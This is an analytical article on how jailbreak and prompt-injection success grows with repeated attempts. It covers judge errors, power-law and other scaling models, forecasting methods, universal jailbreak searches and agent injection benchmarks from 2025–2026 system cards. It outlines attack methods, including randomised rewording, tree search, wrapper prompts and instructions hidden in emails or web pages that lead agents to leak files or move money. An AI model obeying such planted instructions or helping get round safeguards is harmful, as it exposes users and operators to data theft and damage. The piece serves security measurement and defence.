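The more attempts an attacker makes, the more chances the judge has to err. Suppose a model never gives a harmful reply, but the judge wrongly flags 2.3% of its harmless ones. If the errors are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in 100 attempts at a request is 1 − 0.977^100, or about 90%, so the model would seem to fail on about nine requests in ten. Because an error rate that hardly matters for single replies can produce almost the whole result of a best-of-N test, the manual reading by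 Hughes and colleagues is very important to their figures.

In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) showed how large the effect can be in practice. They sent each of 50 harmful requests to Llama 2, a small open model from 2023, 100 times with identical wording, then judged the replies in several ways.

| How they judged the replies | Requests with at least one success |
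|---|---|
| The reply contains no listed refusal phrase | 100% |
| A classifier trained on human preferences scores it as risky | 80% |
| A language model finds it specific and convincing, and not a refusal | 50% |
| Informal reading by a researcher | about 42% |

Some of the replies that contained no refusal phrase were incoherent text that included a few words from the request. The problem was worse for attacks that translated the requests into less common languages. These attacks succeeded in 96% of cases across three models according to the refusal-phrase test, but in 2.7% according to a judge looking at the content. Many of the supposed successes on one model were translations of the request back into English.

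The corrected results still support the main claim about repetition. Llama 2 answered none of the 50 requests by any automated measure when asked once, but gave a real answer to between two-fifths and half of them when asked 100 times. The exact figure is uncertain because Nguyen and colleagues tested only small open models and used no formal criteria in their manual reading. Neither the 100% nor the 0% from single attempts accurately measures harm.

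Judges that assess content also differ in how harmful a reply must be to count as a success. Zhang, Liu and colleagues ran a best-of-100 attack against a defended Llama model and got a harmful reply to 67 of 100 requests (*Depth, Not Breadth*, 2026). When they counted only replies with details that someone could act on, the number fell to 24. Hughes and colleagues accepted incomplete answers, arguing that even fragments can be misused, though they described most of their successes as comprehensive. Their 89% is therefore the share of requests for which GPT-4o gave at least some relevant information. The share for which it gave complete, usable instructions would be lower.

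### When a hundred attempts are really one

Zhang and colleagues also argue that a best-of-N figure is meaningful only if the attempts differ. They learned this from a fault in their own experiment. One of their attacks disguised each request the same way every time, and they had set the target model to give its most probable reply, so a hundred attempts were the same attempt repeated, apart from tiny variations in how the hardware ran the calculations. Every stored reply was genuine, so reading the replies would not have revealed the problem.

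The researchers turned on random sampling and reran all the tests. As a check, they also recommend dividing the number of distinct replies to each request by the number of attempts. In their main repeated tests, the typical value was between 0.97 and 1. A value near zero usually means that the experimenter has copied one attempt many times, although a filter that always returns the same refusal message will also produce it.

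The original experiment does not have this fault, because Hughes and colleagues varied the prompt at random and kept random sampling on. But a developer who tests a model 10,000 times with a fixed prompt and no random sampling learns roughly as much as from testing it once, and could easily mistake a weak defence for a strong one.

The number of attempts also affects comparisons between attacks. In one of Nguyen and colleagues' tests, an attack that repeatedly reworded the request succeeded on 64% of requests, against 32% for one that used a fictional scenario. The rewording attack had up to 25 replies, while the fictional scenario had one. When the researchers allowed each at most five replies, the fictional scenario succeeded on 66% of requests and the rewording attack on 16%. They had also reduced the rewording attack from five parallel searches to one, so the number of replies may not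 explain the whole reversal.

### Automated attacks on the models of 2026

Researchers who studied the random loop again in 2026 mostly used open models that they could run themselves. *Escaping Alignment* (2026), for example, largely adds noise directly to the numbers that represent the text inside the model, which a company's public interface doesn't allow. The evidence on recent commercial models comes from other automated attacks, many of which use the model's refusals to improve the next attempt.

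In June 2026, Franco's *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* tested Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Fable 5 on 7,826 harmful requests. These ranged from malware and child exploitation to propaganda and bad legal advice. The attacker was an open model with its refusals removed. In the strongest attack, a tree search, the attacker wrote several versions of a request, kept the most promising and developed them further, for up to three rounds. Three other models judged the apparent successes, and Franco counted those that at least two confirmed.

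| Attack | Claude Opus 4.8 | Claude Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Tree search | 11.5% | 6.1% |
| Rewriting one prompt after each refusal (incomplete runs) | 8.0% | 4.3% |
| One persuasive rewording | 3.7% | 0.5% |
| Fixed disguises, such as codes and role-play | 0.2% | under 0.1% |

Franco concluded that even the best models "remain reliably breakable under sustained automated pressure". That is true for an attacker who will accept any of thousands of harmful answers, as the attacks produced 1,620 from Opus 4.8 and 702 from Fable 5. It is much less true for someone who wants one particular answer, since the tree search failed on about 94% of the requests to Fable 5. The search's success rate on Fable 5 also varied greatly by subject, at 13.7% for child-safety requests but only 0.4% for cybersecurity requests.

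The very low figures for fixed disguises suggest that simple tricks with the form of a request work much less well than in 2024. But Franco tried only six disguises per request, once each. Claude 3.5 Sonnet also looked safe when asked once, failing on 0.6% of requests, but it failed on 78% after 10,000 attempts. We can't tell from Franco's results how the newer models would do against a search that long.

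The choice of judges affected these results too. One of the three had confirmed almost everything it was given, so a majority needed only one of the other two. When five models re-judged the attacks and at least four had to agree, the tree-search rates fell to 8.5% for Opus 4.8 and 5.0% for Fable 5. The same panel then judged attacks on the newer Fable 5.1. The tree search succeeded on 8.8% of the requests, and a single persuasive rewording succeeded on 7.6%, up from 0.4% for Fable 5. The attacker was also a newer model, which may account for part of the increase, but developers can't assume that a new version is as resistant as its predecessor.

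In *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) at FAR.AI, an AI safety research organisation, looked for universal jailbreaks. They defined these as fixed wrappers that work on more than 75% of the requests in a dangerous field such as biological weapons or hacking. A universal jailbreak is more useful to an attacker than one harmful answer because the attacker can put almost any question from that field into it. The researchers assembled 1,000 wrappers at random from known techniques, and an experienced tester designed another 500.

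The random search found 63 universal jailbreaks for Grok 4.5, at about $58 each, and 18 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, at about $278 each. The expert's set contained 385 for Grok and 231 for Gemini. Neither set contained a universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. Since all 1,000 random wrappers failed on those two models, the rule of three suggests that fewer than about 0.3% of such wrappers would pass the test on them.

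The test was strict. Timm and colleagues compared their automated judge with human labels and found that it wrongly flagged 2.3% of harmless replies but missed 23.6% of real jailbreaks. If the misses were spread evenly, a wrapper that worked on 95% of requests would score about 73%, just below the threshold. The researchers also left out attacks that adapt to the model's replies, because these were too expensive to run at that scale. Their result for Fable 5 is therefore compatible with Franco's, which used a tree search to write new prompts for each request and covered many subjects that developers guard less closely.

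A later test of GPT-5.6 Sol shows how much an attack's success rate can depend on how new the attack is. In *For Research Purpose Only* (2026), four existing automated attacks each scored 0% on 50 requests. One version of a newly developed attack scored 38% according to a GPT-4 judge and 36% according to Llama Guard, a safety classifier. Another version scored 8% according to the GPT-4 judge and 50% according to Llama Guard.

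## How success grows with attempts, and how far it can be predicted

The best-of-N attack got harmful answers from Claude 3.5 Sonnet on 41% of 159 requests within 100 attempts each. If every request had the same chance of success on every attempt, that chance would be about 0.53%, because 1 − (1 − 0.0053)^100 ≈ 0.41. A thousand attempts would then succeed on 99.5% of the requests, and 10,000 would succeed on all of them. But Hughes and colleagues measured only 78% after 10,000 attempts, with about 35 requests still producing nothing harmful.

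Success rose slowly but in a regular way. For most models, Hughes and colleagues could describe it with two fitted numbers, *a* and *b*, where log is the natural logarithm:

−log(ASR@N) ≈ *a*N^(−*b*)

When the success rate is high, −log(ASR@N) is close to 1 − ASR@N, the share of requests that no attempt has broken. Each tenfold increase in attempts therefore divides this unbroken share by roughly the same factor, 10^*b*. This is a power law, which appears as a straight line on a graph with logarithmic scales on both axes. Based on the two figures for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, *b* is about 0.28, so ten times as many attempts only about halves −log(ASR@N). If every request had the same success rate per attempt, the unbroken share would shrink much faster, by a constant factor with every attempt.

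Many of the models had similar values of *b*, while *a* varied widely. A line fitted to the first 1,000 predicted the success rate for text inputs at 10,000 attempts with an average error of 4.4 percentage points. The forecasts were consistently too low for the models on which the attack ended up most successful.

### Why the hardest requests set the pace

Applying the average success rate to every request overestimates how many will be broken, because some requests are much harder to break than others. Suppose attempts succeed 10% of the time on half the requests and 0.1% of the time on the other half. The average is about 5%, and if every request had that rate, 100 attempts at each would break 99.4% of them. With the actual rates, 100 attempts would break almost all of the easy half but less than a tenth of the hard half, or 55% overall. Almost all further successes would have to come from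 the hard half.

Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) developed this idea into a general explanation in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*. They reanalysed the jailbreaking data along with an earlier experiment that had produced the same kind of curve, in which language models repeatedly attempted mathematics problems. For each request or problem, the chance of continued failure fell exponentially, as the simple formula predicts, and only the average across them followed a power law.

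To see how this happens, let *p* be the success rate of one request. The chance that N attempts all fail is (1 − *p*)^N, or about e^(−N*p*) when *p* is small. This is close to zero if *p* is well above 1/N and close to one if *p* is well below it. After N attempts, the unbroken requests are therefore mainly those with success rates below about 1/N, and the shape of the curve depends on how many of these there are. If the density of requests near *p* = 0 is *Cp*^(*b*−1), averaging over them gives

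1 − ASR@N ≈ ∫ *Cp*^(*b*−1) e^(−N*p*) d*p* = *C*Γ(*b*) N^(−*b*)

where Γ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to numbers that are not whole. A smaller *b* means that more requests are bunched near zero, so the curve rises more slowly. Schaeffer and colleagues also proved the converse. Under mild conditions, a power law can arise only if the success rates have this distribution near zero.

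Schaeffer and colleagues also explain why Llama 3 8B was an exception, with success rising faster than any power law. They say the attack succeeded on every request to that model within the allowed attempts, so there were no nearly impossible requests to slow the curve. That result presumably comes from the automated judge, since the manually checked success rate was 94%.

It is less clear why success rates should be distributed like this. Schaeffer and colleagues suggest that people who build test sets deliberately include tasks of varied difficulty, and that researchers are more likely to report striking patterns. Either way, *b* depends on the test set as well as the model, so a developer who dropped the 20 hardest requests would change the curve without changing the model.

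### Forecasting from a hundred attempts

Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, used this explanation to build a forecasting method called SABER. They assume that the success rates of the requests follow a Beta distribution, a family of curves between 0 and 1 with two parameters, α and β. The average rate is α/(α + β), and for large N

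1 − ASR@N ≈ [Γ(α + β)/Γ(β)] N^(−α)

so α takes the place of *b*. With α = 0.4 and β = 4, for example, the average success rate is about 9%. The gamma factor is 1.69 and 100^(−0.4) is 0.158, which leaves 27% of requests unbroken after 100 attempts. ASR@100 is therefore about 73%, and the same calculation puts ASR@1000 at about 89%. If every request had a success rate of 9%, ASR@100 would be over 99.9%.

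The slowdown occurs because the easier requests tend to break first, leaving the harder ones. Among requests that have resisted N attempts, the average success rate per attempt is α/(α + β + N). In the example, this rate falls from 9% at the start to 0.38% after 100 failures and 0.04% after 1,000. For large N it is close to α/N, so making 1% more attempts breaks about 0.4% of the remaining requests.

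To make a forecast, a tester tries each request *n* times, counts the successes and finds the α and β that best fit the counts. The recommended version of SABER then starts from the measured success rate at *n* attempts and uses only α to project forward:

1 − ASR@N ≈ (1 − ASR@*n*) × (*n*/N)^α

If 100 attempts break 75% of the requests and α is 0.4, then 1,000 attempts should leave 25% × 0.398, or about 10%, unbroken.

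Feng and colleagues tested this on GPT-4.1-mini and Llama 3.1 8B, using three attacks, two automated judges and the 159 HarmBench requests. They made 10,000 attempts at each request to find the true ASR@1000, then predicted it from 100 attempts. SABER's mean absolute error was 1.66 percentage points, compared with 12.04 for a baseline method.

That baseline was easy to beat. It assumes each request's true success rate equals its observed rate, so a request with no successes in 100 attempts is predicted never to succeed. A request with even one success has an observed rate of at least 1%, which makes success within 1,000 attempts almost certain. The baseline therefore effectively predicts that success will stop growing after the first 100 attempts. In several of the 12 combinations, the true success rate was also close to 100%, which left little room for error. SABER's largest error was about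 six points, with a prediction of 82.5% against a true rate of 88.6%. Its predictions were more often too low than too high, and a low prediction is the more dangerous error for a developer deciding whether a model is safe to release.

The number of requests matters as much as the number of attempts at each. In a simulation with 10,000 total attempts, Feng and colleagues estimated α best with about 10 attempts at each of 1,000 requests. The forecast depends on how much requests differ, and a tester learns little about that by trying a few of them thousands of times.

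### When the weaker attack becomes the stronger one

The same tests showed why ranking attacks by single attempts can mislead. Against GPT-4.1-mini, Feng and colleagues compared the random changes in wording with ADV-LLM, a model trained to write text that weakens refusals when added to a request. ADV-LLM had the higher success rate at one attempt, but the random changes had overtaken it by 15 attempts. After 1,000 attempts, the random changes had succeeded on 93% of the requests, compared with 75% for ADV-LLM.

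The fitted distributions suggest that repetition added little to ADV-LLM because it usually worked on some requests and almost never on others. The random changes seldom worked on any given attempt, but fewer requests were nearly immune to them. A developer who tested each attack only once would have prepared for ADV-LLM, although the random changes were the greater threat over many attempts.

The Beta assumption does not always hold. In Feng and colleagues' own checks, it fit reasonably well in nine of the 12 combinations. It fit less well when Zhang and colleagues applied a modified version of SABER to one of their own attacks. They measured a success rate of 67% after 100 attempts, but the fitted curve gave 55% at that point and only 64.5% at 1,000, still below the rate measured at 100. A single Beta curve could not match the results because some requests succeeded on nearly every attempt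 and many others only rarely. Starting from the measured point, as the recommended version of SABER does, would have removed the error at 100 attempts but not the error in the curve's shape. Zhang and colleagues drew no conclusions about larger numbers of attempts.

### Whether the exponent stays fixed

With a fixed exponent, some requests hold out for a very long time. Halder, Banerjee and Pehlevan (2026), in *Jailbreak Scaling Laws for Large Language Models*, argue that a strong enough attack changes this. Their formula adds an exponential term to the power law:

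1 − ASR@N ≈ *C*N^(−ν) e^(−μN)

If some requests are almost perfectly safe, μ is zero and the power law remains. But if even the safest request has a 1% success rate per attempt, μ is about 0.01, and the exponential term alone cuts the share of requests still unbroken after 1,000 attempts by a factor of more than 20,000.

Halder and colleagues tested open Llama and OLMo models with and without specially optimised strings of text in the prompt, which they call prompt injections although the attacker is the user. Without the strings, success grew with the number of attempts as a power law. With them, it rose much faster on weaker models such as Llama 3.2 3B, while a stronger model, GPT-Turbo-4.5, stayed close to the power law. They concluded that the change depends on the attack's strength relative to the model's safety training.

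Marco Biroli's *Escaping Alignment* (September 2026) disputes both the fixed exponent and this reading of the exponential term. Biroli assumes that success rates are log-normally distributed across requests, meaning that their logarithms follow a bell curve. In the fit for the safety-trained version of Qwen2.5 7B, the typical request succeeds on about 1.2% of attempts, and roughly two-thirds of requests have success rates between 0.2% and 7%.

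A log-normal distribution has fewer nearly impossible requests than a Beta distribution, so the exponent rises as N grows. On this model it rose from 0.33 at 30 attempts to 0.89 at 3,000. With an exponent of 0.33, making ten times as many attempts would leave 47% of the remaining requests unbroken, compared with 13% for an exponent of 0.89. With a stricter judge, the exponents were lower but also rose steadily, from 0.13 to 0.65. If this pattern is general, a power law fitted to early attempts will underestimate later success. The forecasts by Hughes and colleagues and by Feng and colleagues tended to err in that direction.

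Biroli also compared forecasts for up to 10,000 attempts on two Qwen models, using curves fitted to at most 100 altered prompts per request. The log-normal forecasts of the unbroken share were typically wrong by a factor of about 1.2, compared with 1.6 and 1.9 for a fitted Beta curve. The log-normal fit used 300 replies to each altered prompt, or 30,000 replies per request, more than the 10,000 attempts it was predicting. The result supports the log-normal shape, but this method would not save a developer much testing. On the smaller Qwen model, the two forecasts were equally accurate up to about 300 attempts, so the choice between them matters mainly for longer attacks.

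### Why the exponential may come from the test

On a finite test set, the chance of failure eventually falls exponentially with the number of attempts, whatever the wider pattern. This is because the chance that any one request keeps failing falls exponentially, and after enough attempts the hardest request in the set accounts for nearly all the remaining chance of failure. A larger set would probably contain a harder request, which would delay the exponential phase. Biroli checked this by drawing random subsets from 400 requests, and the exponential phase did begin later in larger subsets.

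This does not refute Halder and colleagues, because Biroli did not use their optimised strings. But their results do not rule out Biroli's explanation that the exponential phase is only an effect of the finite test set. A stronger attack raises the success rate of the hardest request, so the phase would start earlier under that explanation too. Repeating Halder and colleagues' experiment with several times as many requests would help to distinguish the two explanations.

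Judges' errors can also create the effect. On Biroli's smaller Qwen model, the main judge, Granite Guardian, marked 4.4% of replies as unsafe, while the HarmBench classifier marked 0.3%. In a manual check, only 14% of the replies flagged by Granite were harmful, compared with 79% of those flagged by HarmBench. On the 20 hardest requests, nearly all of Granite's flags were false alarms. These occurred in about 1.4% of replies, which is enough to make almost any request appear to have drawn a harmful reply within 300 attempts. With Granite as judge, the exponential phase began at around 100 attempts, whereas with HarmBench it had not begun by 10,000.

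Biroli tested five open models with 3 to 9 billion parameters, from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families. One had no safety training, and only the two safety-trained Qwen models were included in the run of 10,000 attempts. Most of the attacks used noise inside the model, although a smaller test with altered letters fitted the same type of curve. These results don't establish the exponent for a leading commercial model, so a developer would have to measure it.

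### Lowering the curve or flattening it

A defender can make every request harder to break, which lowers the whole curve, or make some requests extremely hard to break, which flattens it. The table compares both with the earlier example, using the exact Beta expression instead of the approximation for large N. In the flattened case, α is 0.1 and β is 1, which leaves the average success rate at 9%.

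| Attempts per request | Original (α = 0.4, β = 4) | Lowered: every rate cut to a tenth | Flattened: same average, wider spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9% | 0.9% | 9% |
| 10 | 41% | 8% | 25% |
| 100 | 74% | 40% | 40% |
| 1,000 | 89% | 74% | 52% |
| 10,000 | 96% | 89% | 62% |

Lowering the curve helps most against accidents and casual attackers, who make only a few attempts. A more persistent attacker can get the same result with about ten times as many attempts. The $9 run that succeeded on half of the requests to GPT-4o would then cost about $90, which would deter few serious attackers. A better attack can also cancel the gain. Adding invented exchanges to the best-of-N attack on Claude 3.5 Sonnet cut the attempts needed by a factor of about 22.

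In this example, flattening the curve makes no difference to the average user, but it greatly reduces the gain from repeated attempts. Going from 100 to 10,000 attempts adds 22 percentage points in the flattened case and 49 in the lowered one. The flattened curve protects against persistence because about four in ten requests have a success rate below one in 10,000. The tradeoff is that about 7% of requests succeed more than half the time. Using the log-normal curve, Biroli similarly concludes that a wide spread of difficulty gives more protection against very many attempts but less against a few.

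Whether that is a good exchange depends on which requests are easy. An attack success rate counts every request equally, although instructions for a nerve agent matter far more than an insulting poem. In real models, how easily attacks succeed does vary by subject, as Franco's results for Claude Fable 5 showed. A developer would want the most dangerous requests to be the hardest, and a single curve for the whole test set cannot show whether they are.

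Flattening also gives no protection against someone who will accept any harmful answer. Feng and colleagues consider an attacker who picks a new harmful request at random for each attempt. The chance of at least one success then depends only on the average rate, according to the formula from the start of this section. After 100 attempts, the chance is over 99.9% in the original and flattened cases, but about 60% in the lowered case. This matters to a company that wants to avoid an embarrassing screenshot, since almost any harmful answer would provide one.

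Zhang and colleagues found that the share of individual attempts a defence stops can be a poor guide to how well it withstands repeated attempts. They tested two defences on Gemma 2 9B, making 100 attempts at each of 100 requests. One defence stopped 99.8% of attempts and the other 95.6%, so the second let through roughly 20 times as many. Yet at least one attempt succeeded on 12 requests under the first defence and 10 under the second, because the first defence's few failures were scattered over many requests while the second's were concentrated on a small number. The difference between 12 and 10 is too small to show which defence is better, since rerunning one of the tests on the same model changed the count from 15 to 8. But a test that made only one attempt per request would have made the first defence look far better against attackers who keep trying.

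If a defence reduced some success rates to exactly zero, the curve would level off below 100%. Feng and colleagues include a version of their formula for this case, but repeated attempts cannot establish that a rate is zero. By the rule of three, 10,000 attempts without a success show only that the rate is probably below 0.03%. A developer can know that the rate is zero only from the system's design, for example because a read-only login rejects every command to delete a record.

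### Attackers who learn between attempts

These laws all assume that a request's success rate stays the same from one attempt to the next. This holds when an attacker changes the wording at random, but an attacker who studies each refusal and improves the next prompt raises the success rate over time.

Suppose an attacker starts with a 0.1% success rate on a request and doubles it after every ten failures. The chance of success within 70 attempts is then 73%, compared with 7% for an attacker whose rate stays at 0.1%. The two attackers have identical odds during the first ten attempts, so no forecast based on those attempts could distinguish them. The slowdown caused by hard requests may also disappear, because an attacker who learns can turn a hard request into an easy one.

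Biroli explicitly excludes attacks that refine their prompts step by step. Halder and colleagues used strings produced by such attacks, but their N includes only the replies sampled with the finished string, not the work of finding it. Feng and colleagues likewise began counting attempts only after ADV-LLM had been trained.

*Systematic Scaling Analysis of Jailbreak Attacks in Large Language Models* covers a wider range of attacks, including some that refine their own prompts. It measures the attacker's computing effort instead of the number of attempts, which makes sense because planning one good attempt may take more computation than sending many random ones. It fits a saturating exponential, a curve that rises quickly at first and then levels off.

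Even a curve that accounts for learning describes only the attacks it was fitted to. Four older attacks failed completely on GPT-5.6 Sol, so a curve fitted to them would have predicted no successes for the new attack, which succeeded on more than a third of the requests.

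## Prompt injection against AI agents, measured by number of attempts

Developers report their agents' resistance to prompt injection much as Hughes and colleagues reported their jailbreaks, with one attack success rate for a single attempt and higher rates for ten, a hundred or more. But an attempt means something different for prompt injection, because the attacker has to place text where another person's agent will read it and may never learn what the agent did with it.

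The agent also has a harder job than a chatbot that only has to refuse. *PIPETTE* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) points out that an agent facing an injection must ignore the planted instruction and still use the text around it to finish the user's task. An assistant that stopped work whenever an email contained an order would be safe, but it could not process most people's inboxes. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports that, in OpenAI's results, GPT-5.6 seldom failed when attacks came directly through the chat but failed more often when they arrived through tools and outside content.

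### How the tests work

In each test scenario, the agent is given an ordinary job in a simulated environment, such as fixing a bug or sorting a mailbox, and the tester hides an instruction in something the agent will read. The attack succeeds if the agent carries out the hidden instruction, for example by sending a private file to a stranger. Software can often check this from changes in the environment, so the results need not depend on a judge's opinion of how harmful a reply is.

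In its July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic reported four such tests.

| Test | Scenarios | Who wrote the attacks | Attempts per scenario |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect Prompt Injection (IPI) benchmark | 28 | Entrants in a competition, attacking various companies' models | Up to 15 |
| Coding | 40 | An automated attacker trained on earlier models | 200 |
| Computer use (clicking and typing on a screen) | 14 | The same kind of attacker, trained on these scenarios | 200 |
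| Browser | 129 | Professional testers | 10 |

The security company Gray Swan built the IPI benchmark with Anthropic, other developers and two government bodies, the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The benchmark contains 1,130 attacks from a public competition (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026), all of which worked well across several models. Entrants looked for injections that would make an agent leak private data, destroy data, compromise a system or move money.

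Each attempt in this benchmark is an attack from an existing collection, not one developed against the new model. If a scenario has 40 attacks and two of them work on the model, one attack picked at random has a 5% chance of success. With 15 different attacks picked at random, the chance that at least one works is 1 − (25 × 24)/(40 × 39), or about 62%. The published figure is the average of these chances over all the scenarios.

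The coding and computer-use tests use Shade, Gray Swan's automated attacker, which improves its injections through search, reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) and human advice. For the coding test, Shade refined its injections against earlier models on the 40 scenarios, then attacked the new model on the same 40. In the browser test, the testers' injections reach the model through screenshots or page text, and Anthropic chose environments where the agent always sees them.

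### Opus 4.5 and the independence formula

Results for Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released in November 2025, show how misleading it can be to measure only a single attempt. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports the model's results on a Gray Swan benchmark, which Anthropic's system card identifies as Agent Red Teaming (ART), an older test than IPI. A single strong attack succeeded 4.7% of the time. The success rate rose to 33.6% with ten attempts and 63% with 100. Rival models, including Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.1, had rates as high as 92%.

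If each attempt had an independent 4.7% chance of success, the formula 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k* would give 38% at ten attempts and 99% at 100. The 38% is close to the measured figure, but the 99% is far too high. As with jailbreaks, the harder goals make the success rate rise more slowly than the formula predicts.

Some of the goals seem to have been very hard to achieve. The three figures fit almost exactly if attacks had a 7.5% chance per attempt on 63% of the goals and no chance on the other 37%. That pattern gives success rates of 4.7%, 34% and 63% after 1, 10 and 100 attempts. Three figures can't prove the pattern is right, but the fit suggests that a customer's risk depended heavily on what the attacker wanted. Under this pattern, 100 attempts at one of the easier goals would almost certainly succeed, even though the average across all goals is 63%.

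Anthropic reported a 63% failure rate on ART in late 2025. By the middle of 2026, the benchmark could no longer distinguish between the company's models, which had been at or near the best possible score for several releases. Anthropic has since retired it for this reason.

### The same model in different settings

The results for Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, depend even more on where the attack takes place. According to the technology news site VentureBeat, 200 attempts in a coding environment all failed, even without added safeguards. When the model operated a graphical interface and reasoned at length before acting, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and at least one of 200 attempts succeeded 78.6% of the time. Added safeguards reduced the 200-attempt rate to 57.1%.

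Those two percentages correspond to 11 and 8 out of 14, and Anthropic's later computer-use test had 14 scenarios. If the earlier test was the same size, the safeguards protected three more scenarios. If each attempt had an independent 17.8% chance of success, an attacker would need only eight attempts to reach 78.6%, so here too most of the successes probably came early and from the weaker scenarios.

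A later model, Opus 4.8, did not repeat the perfect score in coding. In the July card, 7.03% of coding attacks succeeded against it when it reasoned first and 17.44% when it did not. Opus 4.8 may have been worse than its predecessor, the scenarios may have changed, or Shade may have become a better attacker. A zero against one version of an attacker isn't enough to tell which of these happened.

The table compares four Claude models in all four settings of the July card. The models reasoned before acting and had no added safeguards. Every row except the first shows the number of scenarios in which at least one attempt succeeded.

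| Test | Opus 4.8 | Mythos 5 | Sonnet 5 | Opus 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IPI, chance of success within 15 attempts | 5.5% | 2.6% | 5.9% | 2.0% |
| Coding, 200 attempts | 23 of 40 | 8 of 40 | 7 of 40 | 13 of 40 |
| Computer use, 200 attempts | 7 of 14 | 4 of 14 | 4 of 14 | 1 of 14 |
| Browser, 10 attempts | 81 of 129 | 71 of 129 | 9 of 129 | 11 of 129 |

Sonnet 5 has the worst result of the four on IPI and the best in coding and in the browser. When Anthropic released Mythos 5 in June 2026, it reported that the model had the best result yet on a Gray Swan injection benchmark, but 29.7% of attacks on it succeeded in the browser test. Reasoning first more than halved attacks' success rate against Opus 4.8 in coding but raised it from 17.8% to 31.5% in the browser. A buyer who plans to use an agent in a browser learns little from its IPI score.

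The number of scenarios broken also gives different information from the share of attempts that succeeded, because successes can be concentrated in a few scenarios. Against Opus 5, 0.54% of the computer-use attempts succeeded, or about 15 out of 2,800, and all of them were in one scenario, where about 1 in 13 attempts worked. In each of the other 13 scenarios, none of 200 attempts worked, so by the rule of three the success rate there is below 1.5% with 95% confidence. Browser attacks on Opus 5 succeeded in 3.70% of all attempts, but in more than 40% of attempts in the 11 scenarios where any succeeded.

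Anthropic also tested the coding and computer-use settings with probes, which inspect what a tool returns before the model acts on it and flag text that looks like a planted instruction. The probes cut the number of coding scenarios in which an attack succeeded from 13 to 4 for Opus 5 and from 23 to 15 for Opus 4.8. They helped much less on computer use, where attacks on Opus 4.8 succeeded in eight scenarios with the probes and seven without, although fewer individual attempts succeeded with the probes. In the browser, Anthropic used auto mode, a stronger safeguard that combines the probes with a classifier that blocks dangerous actions. Auto mode reduced the success rate against Opus 4.8 from 31.5% of attempts to 0.08% (one in 1,290), and against Opus 5 to zero.

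### Comparing companies

On the IPI benchmark, an attacker with one attempt succeeded 0.2% of the time against Opus 5, 0.5% against Opus 4.8 and 3.1% against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Within 15 attempts, the rates rose to 2.0%, 5.5% and 20.0%, so one attempt on Sol was more likely to succeed than 15 on Opus 5. The best model from outside Anthropic was Muse Spark, at 16.5% within 15 attempts, and the weakest version of GPT-5.6 reached 43.9%.

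Anthropic ran its own models without added safeguards and its competitors' models through their public services, which may have had some. If anything, this should have favoured the competitors. Anthropic left Gemini 3.1 Pro out of the direct comparison because competition entrants had attacked that model when they wrote the injections.

The lowest scores are based on very few successful attacks. If the 1,130 attacks are spread evenly over the 28 scenarios, each scenario has about 40. Two successful attacks in one scenario would then give an average success rate of 0.18% at one attempt and 2.2% at 15, close to what Anthropic reported for Opus 5. One more success could account for the gap between Opus 5 and Mythos 5, which scored 2.6%. The gap between Opus 5 and Sol is much less likely to be due to chance, since Sol's 3.1% corresponds to about 35 successful attacks.

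The 0.2% figure is an average over many attacks, so it isn't the chance that a particular malicious page will hijack an agent. Most of the attacks may fail every time while one or two nearly always work. An attacker who finds one of those can put it on a public page without knowing whose agents will read it, and, as Anthropic points out, it can compromise any agent that processes it.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) reported results on a larger version of the benchmark, with 1,810 attacks. The success rate within 15 attempts was 8.5% for GPT-6 Astra and 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Sol had scored 20.0% on the smaller set, so Astra's 8.5% is not directly comparable with the 2.0% for Opus 5. The added attacks may be harder to resist, and the two companies may have tested Sol with different safeguards. In the same month, Anthropic described Claude Mythos 5.1 as its most robust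 model so far on IPI.

### Whether real attackers get that many attempts

Anthropic calls its adaptive tests deliberately permissive. A real attacker usually doesn't know how the target has set up its agent, and is likely to get caught sending 200 versions of a malicious email. On this view, the single-attempt figures are closer to what a company will experience, and the 200-attempt figures are a stress test.

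Attackers targeting widely used products, though, can do much of their searching in private. An attacker can subscribe to the same agent, connect it to their own mailbox, try 200 injections, and then send the victim the one that worked. He and colleagues assume an attacker like this, who knows the defence and can query the agent repeatedly. This testing is less accurate if the victim has an unusual system prompt or private tools, so the best injection may still fail against the victim, but its chance of success should be higher than the single-attempt rate.

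The number of attempts also grows with the number of agents that read an injection. An attacker who doesn't care which company they rob can place one injection where 10,000 agents will read it, and each reading is another attempt that takes almost no extra effort. Detection helps because someone may notice the first few thefts and have the page taken down, but it doesn't protect the first victims.

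### Whether training can solve the problem

The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* made the optimistic case in July 2026, citing no successful attacks across 129 browser scenarios. It contrasted this result with OpenAI's December 2025 admission that prompt injection may never be fully solved.

The zero is weak evidence about training, because Anthropic obtained it with auto mode switched on. Better evidence is the drop in failures with training alone, from 81 of the 129 scenarios for Opus 4.8 to 11 for its successor, Opus 5. OpenAI's own tests also showed an improvement. The share of attacks that succeeded per query fell by a factor of 18, from 3.77% for the previous model to 0.21% for GPT-6 Astra.

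A public challenge had a similarly encouraging result. Fernando Irarrázaval set up an assistant on OpenClaw, a program for running personal AI agents, and invited people to try to extract a secret from it by email. The assistant used Opus 4.6, and its prompt included a short list of things never to do in response to an email, including revealing credentials, running commands and sending data elsewhere. About 2,000 people made 6,000 attempts, and nobody got the secret. The attempts cost $500 in model fees, and Google suspended the email account for receiving too many messages.

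In *What happened after 2,000 people tried to hack my AI assistant*, Willison (2026) was surprised by this and took it as a sign that the laboratories' training makes such attacks much harder. He still advised against using an agent where an injection could do irreversible damage, because 6,000 failed attempts don't guarantee that someone with a more sophisticated approach would also fail.

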